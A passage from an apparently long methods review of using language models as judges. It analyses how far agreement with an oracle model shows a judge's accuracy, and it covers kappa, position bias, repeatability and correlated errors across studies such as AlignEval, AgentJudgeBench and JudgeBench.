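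LLaVA-Critic-7B gives the same verdict as GPT-4o on these answers and captions 69% to 83% of the time, depending on the set. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's description of the best candidates as having "GPT-4-level evaluation performance".

### Ranking models by how they judge

Liu and colleagues used agreement with an oracle to study whether models that judge well also write good answers. If they do, an evaluator could rank new models by their scores on a fixed judging test, without paying for a proprietary model to judge their answers.

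They call this property generation-evaluation consistency and measured it as the Spearman correlation between two rankings of the same 15 models. The first ranked the models by how often GPT-4o, their "preference oracle", preferred each model's answers to a baseline's. The second ranked them as judges, by the Cohen's kappa between each model's verdicts and GPT-4o's. The prompt allowed only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", with no ties and no explanation.

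GPT-4o judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pairs on which its preference changed. This filter removed 58.3% of the AlpacaEval items and 50.7% of the Arena-Hard items. It raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.743 to 0.839 on AlpacaEval and from 0.793 to 0.971 on Arena-Hard.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the discarded pairs were either too similar for an objective preference or cases in which GPT-4o was effectively guessing. But guessing alone cannot explain the 58.3% rate on AlpacaEval. Even if GPT-4o guessed on every pair, choosing one model's answer with probability *p* regardless of its position, its two verdicts would conflict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. The position of the answers must therefore have influenced many of the verdicts.

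The filter removes every pair on which the oracle picks the first answer in both orders. It removes only about half of the pairs on which the oracle chooses at random, because two random choices agree half the time. It removes none of the mistakes that the oracle makes in both orders. If the oracle consistently prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the pair stays in the test, and a candidate that chooses the right answer loses a point. Filtering also makes the test easier, because it keeps the pairs on which the oracle had a clear preference. A high kappa on those pairs is weak evidence of how well a candidate handles close calls.

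GPT-4o supplied both of the rankings behind the high correlation of 0.971. A model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's will write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and will also judge as GPT-4o does, whether or not people share those preferences. When each of the 15 models served as the oracle instead, consistency was generally lower. Llama-3-70B still reached about 0.9 on Arena-Hard, while small models such as Llama-3-8B did much worse.

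The better evidence for the method is its agreement with human votes. Liu and colleagues turned the filtered Arena-Hard items into a benchmark called AlignEval, with 2,671 items and two sets of labels, one from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ranked 23 models by how well each model's judgments matched the labels, then compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which are based on human votes and were adjusted for style. The Spearman correlation was 0.856 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.885 with Claude's. A similar judging test with human labels, from the HelpSteer3 dataset, reached 0.813, perhaps because its instructions were less carefully selected. AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model to evaluate every new model's answers, reached 0.761.

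Two other baselines did better than AlignEval. Having GPT-4o judge the models' Arena-Hard answers directly gave a correlation of 0.911. IFEval, which uses a program instead of a judge model to check whether replies follow instructions such as formatting rules, gave 0.919. Averaging a model's ranks on AlignEval and IFEval raised the correlation to 0.946 for both sets of labels. The 23 models ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to the tiny Gemma 2 2B, and such different models are easier to rank than close competitors. Liu and colleagues caution that Chatbot Arena is not a true gold standard, because its data collection is opaque and may be biased.

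The benchmark's top places show a preference for the label-giver's family:

| Model | Place in Chatbot Arena, among the 23 | Place with GPT-4o's labels | Place with Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 3 | 2 | 7 (tied) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open-weight) | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves nine places in the ranking when only the labels change. The cause may be shared training or shared style. Qwen2.5-72B comes third under both sets of labels, although Arena's voters place it tenth. Comparing the two sets of labels would not reveal that discrepancy.

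AlignEval can therefore cheaply estimate how a model ranks in general quality, since testing a new model requires no calls to a proprietary judge. It does not establish that the labels on individual items are correct. Liu and colleagues also warn that a developer could raise a model's ranking by training it to judge well, without improving its answers.

### Voice agents and their tool calls

Laskar also led *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study in which a program could check the outputs. It tested models that listen to a customer and then call a tool, meaning they send a structured request to another program, such as a hotel search. The researchers converted written requests into speech, including 313 from a dataset called Confetti, which supplies the correct tool call for each one.

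Companies often have no such answers for their own data, so the researchers also had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the outputs, with and without the correct call in the prompt. Each judge returned 1 if it judged the response correct and 0 if not. The first column of figures in the table comes from the program, and the others show the share of responses each judge accepted.

| Model under test | Program's score | GPT-5, correct call hidden | Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct call hidden | GPT-5, correct call shown | Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct call shown |
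|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 70.4 | 81.1 | 89.2 | 78.8 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni (open-weight) | 60.4 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 77.1 | 77.7 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 59.2 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 70.8 | 68.4 |

Laskar and colleagues describe the ranking of the models as broadly stable, with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live first. The one exception is that GPT-5 ranked Qwen3-Omni first when it judged without the correct call. A company without labels would have to judge this way, and in that setting the top-ranked model depends on the choice of proprietary judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored the Gemini model about eight points higher than GPT-5 did.

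The judges accepted far more responses than one would expect from the program's scores. Acceptance rates and scores are not directly comparable, because the program gives partial credit for text that is close to the correct value. But the judges also had an easier standard to apply. The published prompt for judging without the correct call defines a response as accurate if it picks the right tool, or rightly picks none. It doesn't mention the details inside the call, so a judge that followed it exactly could accept a hotel search for the wrong city. Those details were the most common problem when a model handled a written request correctly but failed on the spoken version, accounting for 39.5% of such failures in Qwen3-Omni, 54.3% in GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 57.2% in Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live.

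Laskar and colleagues then compared open-weight Qwen3 judges of different sizes with the two proprietary ones. Judges with at least 8 billion parameters reached about 80% agreement, and the 32-billion-parameter version exceeded 85%. They conclude that open judges are workable for companies that cannot send customer data to an outside service.

These agreement rates should be compared with that of a judge that always returns 1. With the correct call hidden, GPT-5 accepted about 80% of the three models' responses on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 83%, so such a judge would have agreed with them equally often. With the correct call shown, it would have agreed with either about 76% of the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. If a Qwen3 judge and GPT-5 each accept 80% of responses, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of about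 0.38, and 85% gives 0.53. On these assumptions, the larger judge shares some of GPT-5's judgment, but much less than 85% agreement suggests.

To find out which proprietary judge to trust more, two expert co-authors reviewed 200 responses on which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed. They preferred Gemini's verdict in 104 cases (52%) and GPT-5's in 96 (48%). The margin of error for a sample of this size is about seven points either way, so the result is compatible with a real preference for Gemini of up to 59%, or a slight one for GPT-5. Every verdict was either 1 or 0, so in each disagreement one judge accepted the response and the other rejected it. By the experts' standard, each proprietary judge was therefore wrong on about half of the disputed responses, and a Qwen3 judge that sided with either one on them would have been wrong about as often.

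The researchers didn't need an oracle for this on Confetti. They had the correct tool calls, so they could have checked each Qwen3 verdict against them and reported the judge's accuracy. The correct calls are an imperfect standard, though. In one example, a customer asks for the capital of Jamaica and the model correctly answers Kingston, but the dataset lists a tool lookup as the correct call. Both proprietary judges rejected the response when they saw the expected call and accepted it when they didn't.

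In another example, a customer wants a hotel in Portland, and the model asks for dates and preferences before searching. The dataset expects an immediate search. When the judges couldn't see the expected call, GPT-5 rejected the response and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it. The experts agreed with Gemini. An accuracy test on such data would need a rule for reasonable alternatives as well as the list of expected calls.

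### Open judges against GPT and Gemini, with a program as referee

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of result for the same judges. Its 3,808 synthetic workplace tasks require a model to plan a series of tool calls. A program compares each plan with a verified one and scores it from 0 to 1 on four criteria: the choice of tools, the structure of their inputs, the order of the calls and how much of the request the calls cover. Six judges score the same criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1.

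A judge's match with the program is 1 minus the difference between their scores. If the program gives 0.75 and the judge gives 1, the match is 0.75. This is more lenient than accuracy, which counts only identical scores. The table averages these matches over five models that wrote the plans and three difficulty levels. The agreement columns show how often two judges gave identical scores when the prompt included the correct plan.

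| Judge | Agreement with GPT-5.4 | Agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match with program, correct plan shown | Match with program, correct plan hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (open-weight) | 79.7% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 79.8% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 76.4% | 84.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open-weight) | 75.2% | 74.5% | 84.0% | 84.4% |
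| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4% | – | 81.7% | 85.3% |

With the correct plan in the prompt, the two larger open-weight judges matched the program better than any proprietary judge. An evaluator who used GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reference could not have discovered this, because the open judges' agreement with it, around 80%, would have looked like a shortfall on their part. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the program least well of the six judges. Measured against either reference, the two larger open judges still scored well above GPT-OSS-20B, as they did against the program.

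QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B also agreed with each proprietary model more often than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other. The difference nearly disappears when agreement is measured by kappa, which was 0.432 between the two proprietary models and 0.411 to 0.449 between a proprietary model and one of the two larger open judges.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse when they were given the correct plan. Verma and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which a judge sticks too closely to the plan's order of calls and penalises other orders that would work equally well. In a follow-up experiment, they gave Gemini the correct plan for a different task. Its match on medium and hard tasks was the same as with the right plan, which suggests that being given any plan made it stricter, largely regardless of the plan's contents.

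Hiding the plan raised average agreement between judges from 79.1% to 92.6%, and kappa from 0.419 to 0.559, but the six judges' average match with the program was 85.2% in both conditions. The prompt's instructions were to give full marks by default when there was no plan to compare, so the judges gave similar scores to good and bad plans. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the judges had improved.

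The program's scores are also imperfect. A human annotator checked 120 hard tasks and agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores overall, but with only 82.5% of its scores for input structure, where it penalised harmless extra fields. GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts were closest to the annotator's, while QwQ-32B's were closest to the program's.

### Does the choice of oracle usually change the ranking?

The chart and voice studies each include a case where changing the oracle changes the winner. Evidence from a larger set of judges is more reassuring. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?*, scored 22 candidates against GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The candidates judged call summaries, lists of action items and the work of customer-service agents. Each candidate's score averaged kappas for verdicts and rank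 correlations for ratings.

On this scale the two oracles agreed at only 0.62, yet they ranked the candidates almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. But Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest under GPT-6.1-Sol, at 0.65, while two small GPT models scored highest under Claude, at 0.56, just ahead of Gemini's 0.55. The candidates' scores ranged from almost zero to 0.65, so even two rather different oracles could tell strong candidates from weak ones, though they could not settle the order of candidates a few hundredths apart. The study has no human labels for its judging tasks, so it can't show whether the oracles' shared ranking is right.

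The choice of test items may matter more than the choice of reference standard. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges and found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th and 17th on two other benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B ranked 12th on MT-Bench but sixth and third on the other two.

In the contact-centre study, the open-weight Qwen-3.8-27B scored 0.52 under both oracles, well above Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller proprietary model, which scored 0.41 and 0.44. Smaller open judges did much worse, with Qwen-3.5-9B at 0.22 and 0.24 and Gemma-3-4B below 0.1. Formatting no longer explains such low scores, since at least 95.6% of every candidate's ratings of summaries and action items were readable.

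Raw agreement can almost completely hide the failures. In rating how well summaries and action items followed instructions, GPT-6-Luna and Gemma-3-4B each gave exactly the same rating as the oracle, GPT-6.1-Sol, 74.0% of the time. However, the correlation with the oracle's ratings was 0.55 for GPT-6-Luna and 0.05 for Gemma-3-4B. A judge that can't tell good work from bad can still agree this often by giving nearly everything the oracle's most common rating.

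## How much does agreement with an oracle say about accuracy?

An agreement rate combines the items both judges get right with the items both get wrong. A short formula relates the agreement rate to the candidate's accuracy.

### Both right or both wrong

Take items with only two possible verdicts, such as pass and fail. Let *a* be the oracle's accuracy, *q* the candidate's accuracy and *A* their agreement. If the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on a share *aq* of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). But some items are harder than others, so mistakes may coincide more often than that. The covariance *c* measures the excess:

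c = (share of items on which both are wrong) − (1 − a)(1 − q)

Each judge's total number of mistakes is fixed, so if more of them fall on the same items, more items are left on which both judges are right. The excess therefore counts twice:

A = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) + 2c

The formula applies only when there are two possible verdicts, because two wrong verdicts then always match. If a judge can also call a tie, both judges can be wrong in different ways, so the agreement rate is lower than the formula gives.

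An older study of spam filters supplies real numbers. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, took 80,476 emails that the organisers of a filter competition had labelled carefully, and drew two labels for each from web volunteers. Measured against the careful labels, one volunteer set was wrong on 5,535 emails and the other on 5,512, so each was about 93% accurate. Unrelated mistakes would have coincided on about 379 emails, but these coincided on 1,467. That makes *c* about 0.0135, and the three terms are

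A = 0.867 + 0.005 + 0.027 = 0.899

which is the share of emails on which the two sets of labels match.

Agreement understates accuracy here, by about three points. A rearrangement shows why. Let *h* be the share of the oracle's mistakes that the candidate repeats. Then

A − q = (1 − a)(2h − 1)

Agreement is higher than accuracy if the candidate repeats more than half of the oracle's mistakes, and lower if it repeats fewer than half. The second volunteer set repeated 27% of the first set's mistakes. A candidate that is right more than half the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the oracle's, always repeats fewer than half. This fits the pattern that *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) describes for imperfect reference labels in general, where independent errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is and strongly correlated errors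 make it look better.

In one of Foody's simulations, the classifier is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and the reference is right 70% of the time. Because the classifier repeats every mistake in the reference, the two agree on 80% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is also misleading here. With evenly split labels, it would be 0.60 against the reference but 0 against the truth.

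### What 80% agreement leaves open

An evaluator knows *A* from the test and may have estimated *a* from a small labelled sample, but usually doesn't know *c*. The range of possible values for *q* then depends on which items the two models disagree on.

Suppose the oracle is 85% accurate and agreement is 80%. Out of 100 items, the oracle is wrong on 15 and the two judges disagree on 20. With two-way verdicts, exactly one of them is right on each of those 20. The candidate does worst if the oracle is right on all 20. It then shares the oracle's 15 mistakes as well and ends up right on 65 items. It does best if it corrects all 15 of the oracle's mistakes. The other five disagreements must then be its own mistakes, so it is right on 95. In general,

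|a + A − 1| ≤ q ≤ 1 − |a − A|

The table shows four candidates that would all score 80% against this oracle.

| Candidate's accuracy | Oracle's 15 mistakes that it repeats | Mistakes of its own | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15 | 20 | 0.098 |
| 80% | 7.5 | 12.5 | 0.045 |
| 93% | 1.1 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 5 | −0.008 |

Treating 80% agreement with the oracle as 80% accuracy assumes that the candidate repeats exactly half of the oracle's mistakes. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the candidate is about 93% accurate, which makes it more accurate than the oracle.

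The width of the range is twice the oracle's error rate or twice the disagreement rate, whichever is smaller. Judging more items gives a more precise value of *A* but does not narrow the range, because the difference between *A* and *q* is bias rather than sampling noise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the corresponding point about scoring, that the raw share of answers an imperfect judge accepts is generally a biased estimate of the share that are correct.

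Bounds of this kind are older than language models. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived upper and lower limits on a classifier's error rate for cases where its mistakes and the labeller's are related. For unrelated mistakes, they worked out how many imperfect labels are worth one perfect one. In that case an evaluator who knows *a* can solve for the candidate's accuracy:

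q = (A + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

An evaluator who uses an 85%-accurate oracle instead of true labels would need almost four times as many items to measure a 90%-accurate candidate with the same precision.

### How the better judge can come second

By the same arithmetic, the less accurate of two candidates can agree more often with the oracle. In this example, the oracle is again 85% accurate. Candidate X makes fewer mistakes than Candidate Y, and they are unrelated to the oracle's. Candidate Y repeats all the oracle's mistakes and adds five of its own.

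| Out of 100 items | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 90 | 80 |
| Right together with the oracle | 76.5 | 80 |
| Wrong together with the oracle | 1.5 | 15 |
| Agreement with the oracle | 78 | 95 |

X is ten points more accurate but scores 17 points lower on agreement with the oracle. It loses most of those points on items where it is right and the oracle is wrong. A perfect judge would score 85% on this test, and a judge would have to copy all of the oracle's mistakes to score 100%.

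A very high agreement score can be a warning that the candidate shares the oracle's mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, the candidate cannot agree with the oracle more often than the oracle is right. A candidate that agrees 95% of the time with an 85%-accurate oracle must share some of its mistakes.

For a reversal to happen, the candidates must be fairly close or the oracle fairly poor. The difference between two candidates' agreement scores is

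A₁ − A₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + 2(1 − a)(h₁ − h₂)

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the shares of the oracle's mistakes that each repeats. Those shares can differ by 1 at most, so an accuracy gap larger than 2(1 − *a*) always survives. With an 85%-accurate oracle, only a gap of more than 30 points is safe. With a 99%-accurate oracle, anything over two points is.

Spam filters are hard to evaluate with imperfect labels because the best ones make so few mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz calculate that if 6% of the labels were wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% would appear to have a rate between 5.5% and 6.5%. A filter with a true rate of 1% would appear to have one between 5% and 7%, so the worse filter could easily look better. In their own data, though, replacing the careful labels with volunteers' labels swapped only two pairs of adjacent filters in a ranking of 17 based on head-to-head comparisons.

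*GAUGE* (2026) found a similar split when models scored the work of AI agents in retail and airline tasks. Four judge models ranked the agents much as a program did, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, but they could not reliably rank the 11 strongest agents, which were nearly equal. The two newest judges ranked those 11 no better than an older one did.

### When agreement is a good proxy

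Agreement is close to accuracy when the oracle is nearly perfect on the task. The two figures cannot differ by more than the oracle's error rate, so if the oracle is right 98% of the time, agreement is within two percentage points of the candidate's accuracy, no matter how many of the oracle's mistakes the candidate shares.

A mediocre oracle can still be useful if the candidates are much weaker and their errors are unrelated to its own. Against the 85%-accurate oracle, candidates with 60%, 75% and 90% accuracy would then score 57%, 67.5% and 78%. These scores rank the candidates correctly, but they understate the weakest candidate's accuracy by only 3 points and the strongest's by 12. Assuming unrelated errors is a strong assumption, though, because language models' mistakes tend to coincide in practice.

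Low agreement is easier to interpret than high agreement. If an oracle is 95% accurate and a candidate agrees with it on 55% of items, the candidate is at most 60% accurate, regardless of how many errors the two share. An agreement test with a good oracle can therefore rule out poor judges quite safely. It is much less able to pick the best of the good ones, which evaluators often use it for.

All of this depends on *a*, the oracle's accuracy, which can differ from task to task. Close agreement with people on chat answers therefore does not show how accurate an oracle is on physics problems.

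### Twenty-one judges on three kinds of label

The 21-judge study by Norman and colleagues shows how much *a* can vary. In March and April 2026, they ran models from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. One benchmark, MT-Bench, contributed 2,391 comparisons with human preference labels. The other two use a different kind of label.

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. They took difficult questions with known answers, in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only questions that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers, their style is much the same, and a judge has to rely mostly on the content.

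Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when prompted to write its own answer first, chose correctly on 56.6% of pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a verdict that changed as wrong, so a judge that guessed afresh each time would score 25%. Their description of the result as slightly better than random guessing is therefore too harsh. Norman and colleagues report 66.7% for the same model in their agreement test, where it judged each pair once.

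RewardBench gathers pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, from earlier preference datasets in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning. Its original purpose was to test reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. Norman and colleagues used 2,981 of its pairs. RewardBench is easier than JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues note that the best reward models reach up to 97% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, perhaps because their training sets included similar data.

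The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the benchmark's labels for seven of the 21 models.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open-weight) | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 |
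| MiniMax M2.7 (open-weight) | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |

GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B perform almost equally on MT-Bench, but GPT-OSS 120B's kappa on JudgeBench is more than twice GPT-4o's. Validating GPT-4o on chat preferences would not have shown an evaluator that it was much weaker than GPT-OSS 120B at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Part of the difference on JudgeBench comes from how the benchmark was made. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the pairs come from questions on which it was inconsistent, so they are unusually hard for GPT-4o to judge. Tan and colleagues tested this by making a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o did no better on Claude's pairs, scoring 53.9%, which suggests that they were harder in general. RewardBench doesn't select its pairs by GPT-4o's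 failures, and GPT-OSS 120B is clearly ahead of GPT-4o there too, at 0.880 against 0.745.

GPT-4o is right on about 67% of JudgeBench's pairs, and GPT-OSS 120B is right on about 85%. If an evaluator used GPT-4o as the oracle, GPT-OSS 120B would agree with it on about 62% of pairs if their errors were unrelated, and on at most 81% under any pattern of errors. GPT-4o-mini, which is right on about 68%, would score above that 62% if it shared more than about 41% of GPT-4o's mistakes. It would share about 32% of them by chance.

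Such a result matters more because a proprietary oracle is not always among the best judges. Five open-weight models beat GPT-4o on JudgeBench. The best proprietary models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose correctly on about 96% of the pairs, so either would make a far better oracle for this kind of question. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered some of their scores. In Tan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 70.6% to 80.9% when allowed more reasoning.

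A model's ability to judge answers to a problem seems to track its ability to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the answer pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The match is looser within subjects, since all four models were better at solving coding problems than at judging them. Still, an evaluator should not assume that an oracle can grade a task it can't do.

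### Why the rankings move

Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, falling on JudgeBench, where MiniMax M2.7 rose 12 places. The paper reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three throughout, but its table ranks Opus fourth on RewardBench.

Many of the changes in rank mean little because the judges' scores on MT-Bench are so close together. They range from 0.376 to 0.511, and neighbouring judges are less than 0.01 apart on average. On JudgeBench, scores range from 0.271 to 0.875. A difference that can move a judge down several places on MT-Bench would hardly affect its rank on JudgeBench.

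Noise in the human labels may explain some of the crowding. Suppose people share a preference on every pair, and each person reports it with the same probability, making errors independently. The 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench would then mean that each person reported the shared preference about 89% of the time. A judge that always found that preference would match a single vote only about 89% of the time, and the best of the 21 judges reached 85%. This model is crude, because people differ in taste as well as in how carefully they vote. But human votes are also an imperfect reference, and the agreement formula applies to them too.

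*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which covers tasks such as summarising code, reports that when human raters disagree, comparing judges with a single label pooled from the raters' votes often makes the judges appear to match or surpass people.

### Is the gap between 85% and 0.48 due to chance?

Norman and colleagues' main result is that raw agreement on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa removes, but chance agreement explains less than half of it.

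Without ties, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70, which accounts for 15 of the 37 points between 85% and the kappa of 0.48. The other 22 points come from the ties, which the raw agreement leaves out and the kappa appears to include.

The same holds for the 21 judges as a group. Without ties, their average raw agreement of 83% would give a kappa of 0.66, so chance would account for about 17 points of the 38.6-point average gap.

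The lower kappa is still informative. If people see no difference between two answers and a judge names a winner, the judge disagrees with them, and an evaluator who needs a judge to recognise ties should count that disagreement. But the comparison does not show that chance inflates an 85% agreement rate by 37 points.

The paper also gives a mistaken reason for the smaller gap on the other two benchmarks. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, from 82% for a 90–10 split to 50% for an even one, but the paper says they raise it. Its discussion section puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about a third.

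In RewardBench's usual layout, the better answer always comes first, so the correct label is always "A". This extreme imbalance makes kappa zero for every judge, regardless of accuracy, because a judge's observed agreement and its chance agreement both equal the share of cases in which it outputs "A". Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the answers to get usable kappa values.

After shuffling, the labels are roughly balanced, so kappa is about 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement. Raw agreement therefore exceeds kappa by about 1 − p, which is the judge's error rate. The average error rate is 9% on RewardBench and 21% on JudgeBench, close to the average gaps of 10 and 24 points that the paper reports. The gap is smallest on RewardBench because the judges make the fewest mistakes there.

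### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

Evaluators sometimes defend an oracle by showing that it gives the same verdicts when rerun. Norman and colleagues repeated each judgment three to five times for 17 of the judges. Their repeatability score, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, is 1 when every run is identical. They also swapped the order of the answers and measured position bias as how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first was from 50%.

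| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts that change when answers swap, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B (open-weight) | 0.992 | 0.192 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open-weight) | 0.888 | 0.020 | 15.6% | 0.715 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge and also the most biased by position. It chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would do so 50% of the time. MiniMax M2.7 was the least repeatable judge on MT-Bench, yet its kappa on JudgeBench was more than twice Qwen's. All runs used temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, so high repeatability was expected and is weak evidence of good judgment.

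Low repeatability is still a problem, but it is easier to address. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran judges 50 times per question and attributes 44.7% of the variation in their scores to noise within the same judge. It estimates that a 100-question comparison run once contains about 14 incorrect outcomes, and that a majority vote over 11 runs reduces this to about five. "Incorrect" here seems to mean different from the judge's own consensus, so the vote recovers the judge's usual decision, which may itself be wrong.

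Random errors by the oracle are unlikely to coincide with a candidate's mistakes, so they mostly lower every candidate's agreement score, but a bias can raise the score of a candidate that shares it. If the oracle and a candidate both favour the first answer and see the pairs in the same order, they will make many of the same mistakes. In the extreme case, two judges that always choose the first answer agree on every item and give the same verdicts when rerun, yet they are right only half the time if the order is random.

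## Why do different models make the same mistakes?

Position bias causes some shared mistakes, but models also choose the same wrong answers on questions where order has no effect. Most pairs of models do so more often than chance would predict, even when different companies made them. The cause is harder to identify, because a difficult question or a faulty answer key can produce the same pattern as shared training.

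### How often do models choose the same wrong answer?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions, where shared mistakes are easy to count. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. This keeps two good models from looking similar just because both know the right answers.

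On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Agreement was above chance for every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

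More accurate models matched more often. In a regression on the Helm data, two models from the same company matched 2.2 points more often than other pairs of the same accuracy. The regression also predicted that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added 5.0.

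Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. The resulting error in a model's score is

judged accuracy − true accuracy = (share of questions on which both choose the same wrong option) − (share on which the model is right and the judge is wrong)

If questions have four options and the models' errors are unrelated, a judge's scores will be too low for any model that does better than guessing. In practice, the judges tended to score models weaker than themselves too high, especially models from their own company. They scored stronger models too low, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as wrong.

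*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Its measure, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa but defines the two agreement rates differently. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that have the same accuracies as the original pair and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each 60% accurate on ten-option questions and always certain of their answers, expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.38. If they give the same answer 55% of the time, CAPA is about 0.28.

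Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding, but the two studies are not fully independent, since both used answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

Similarity also affected grading. Nine open-weight judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The scores they gave a model correlated with its similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average. Part of this is because more accurate models are more likely to resemble a good judge, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although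 the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

### Nine judges, about two votes

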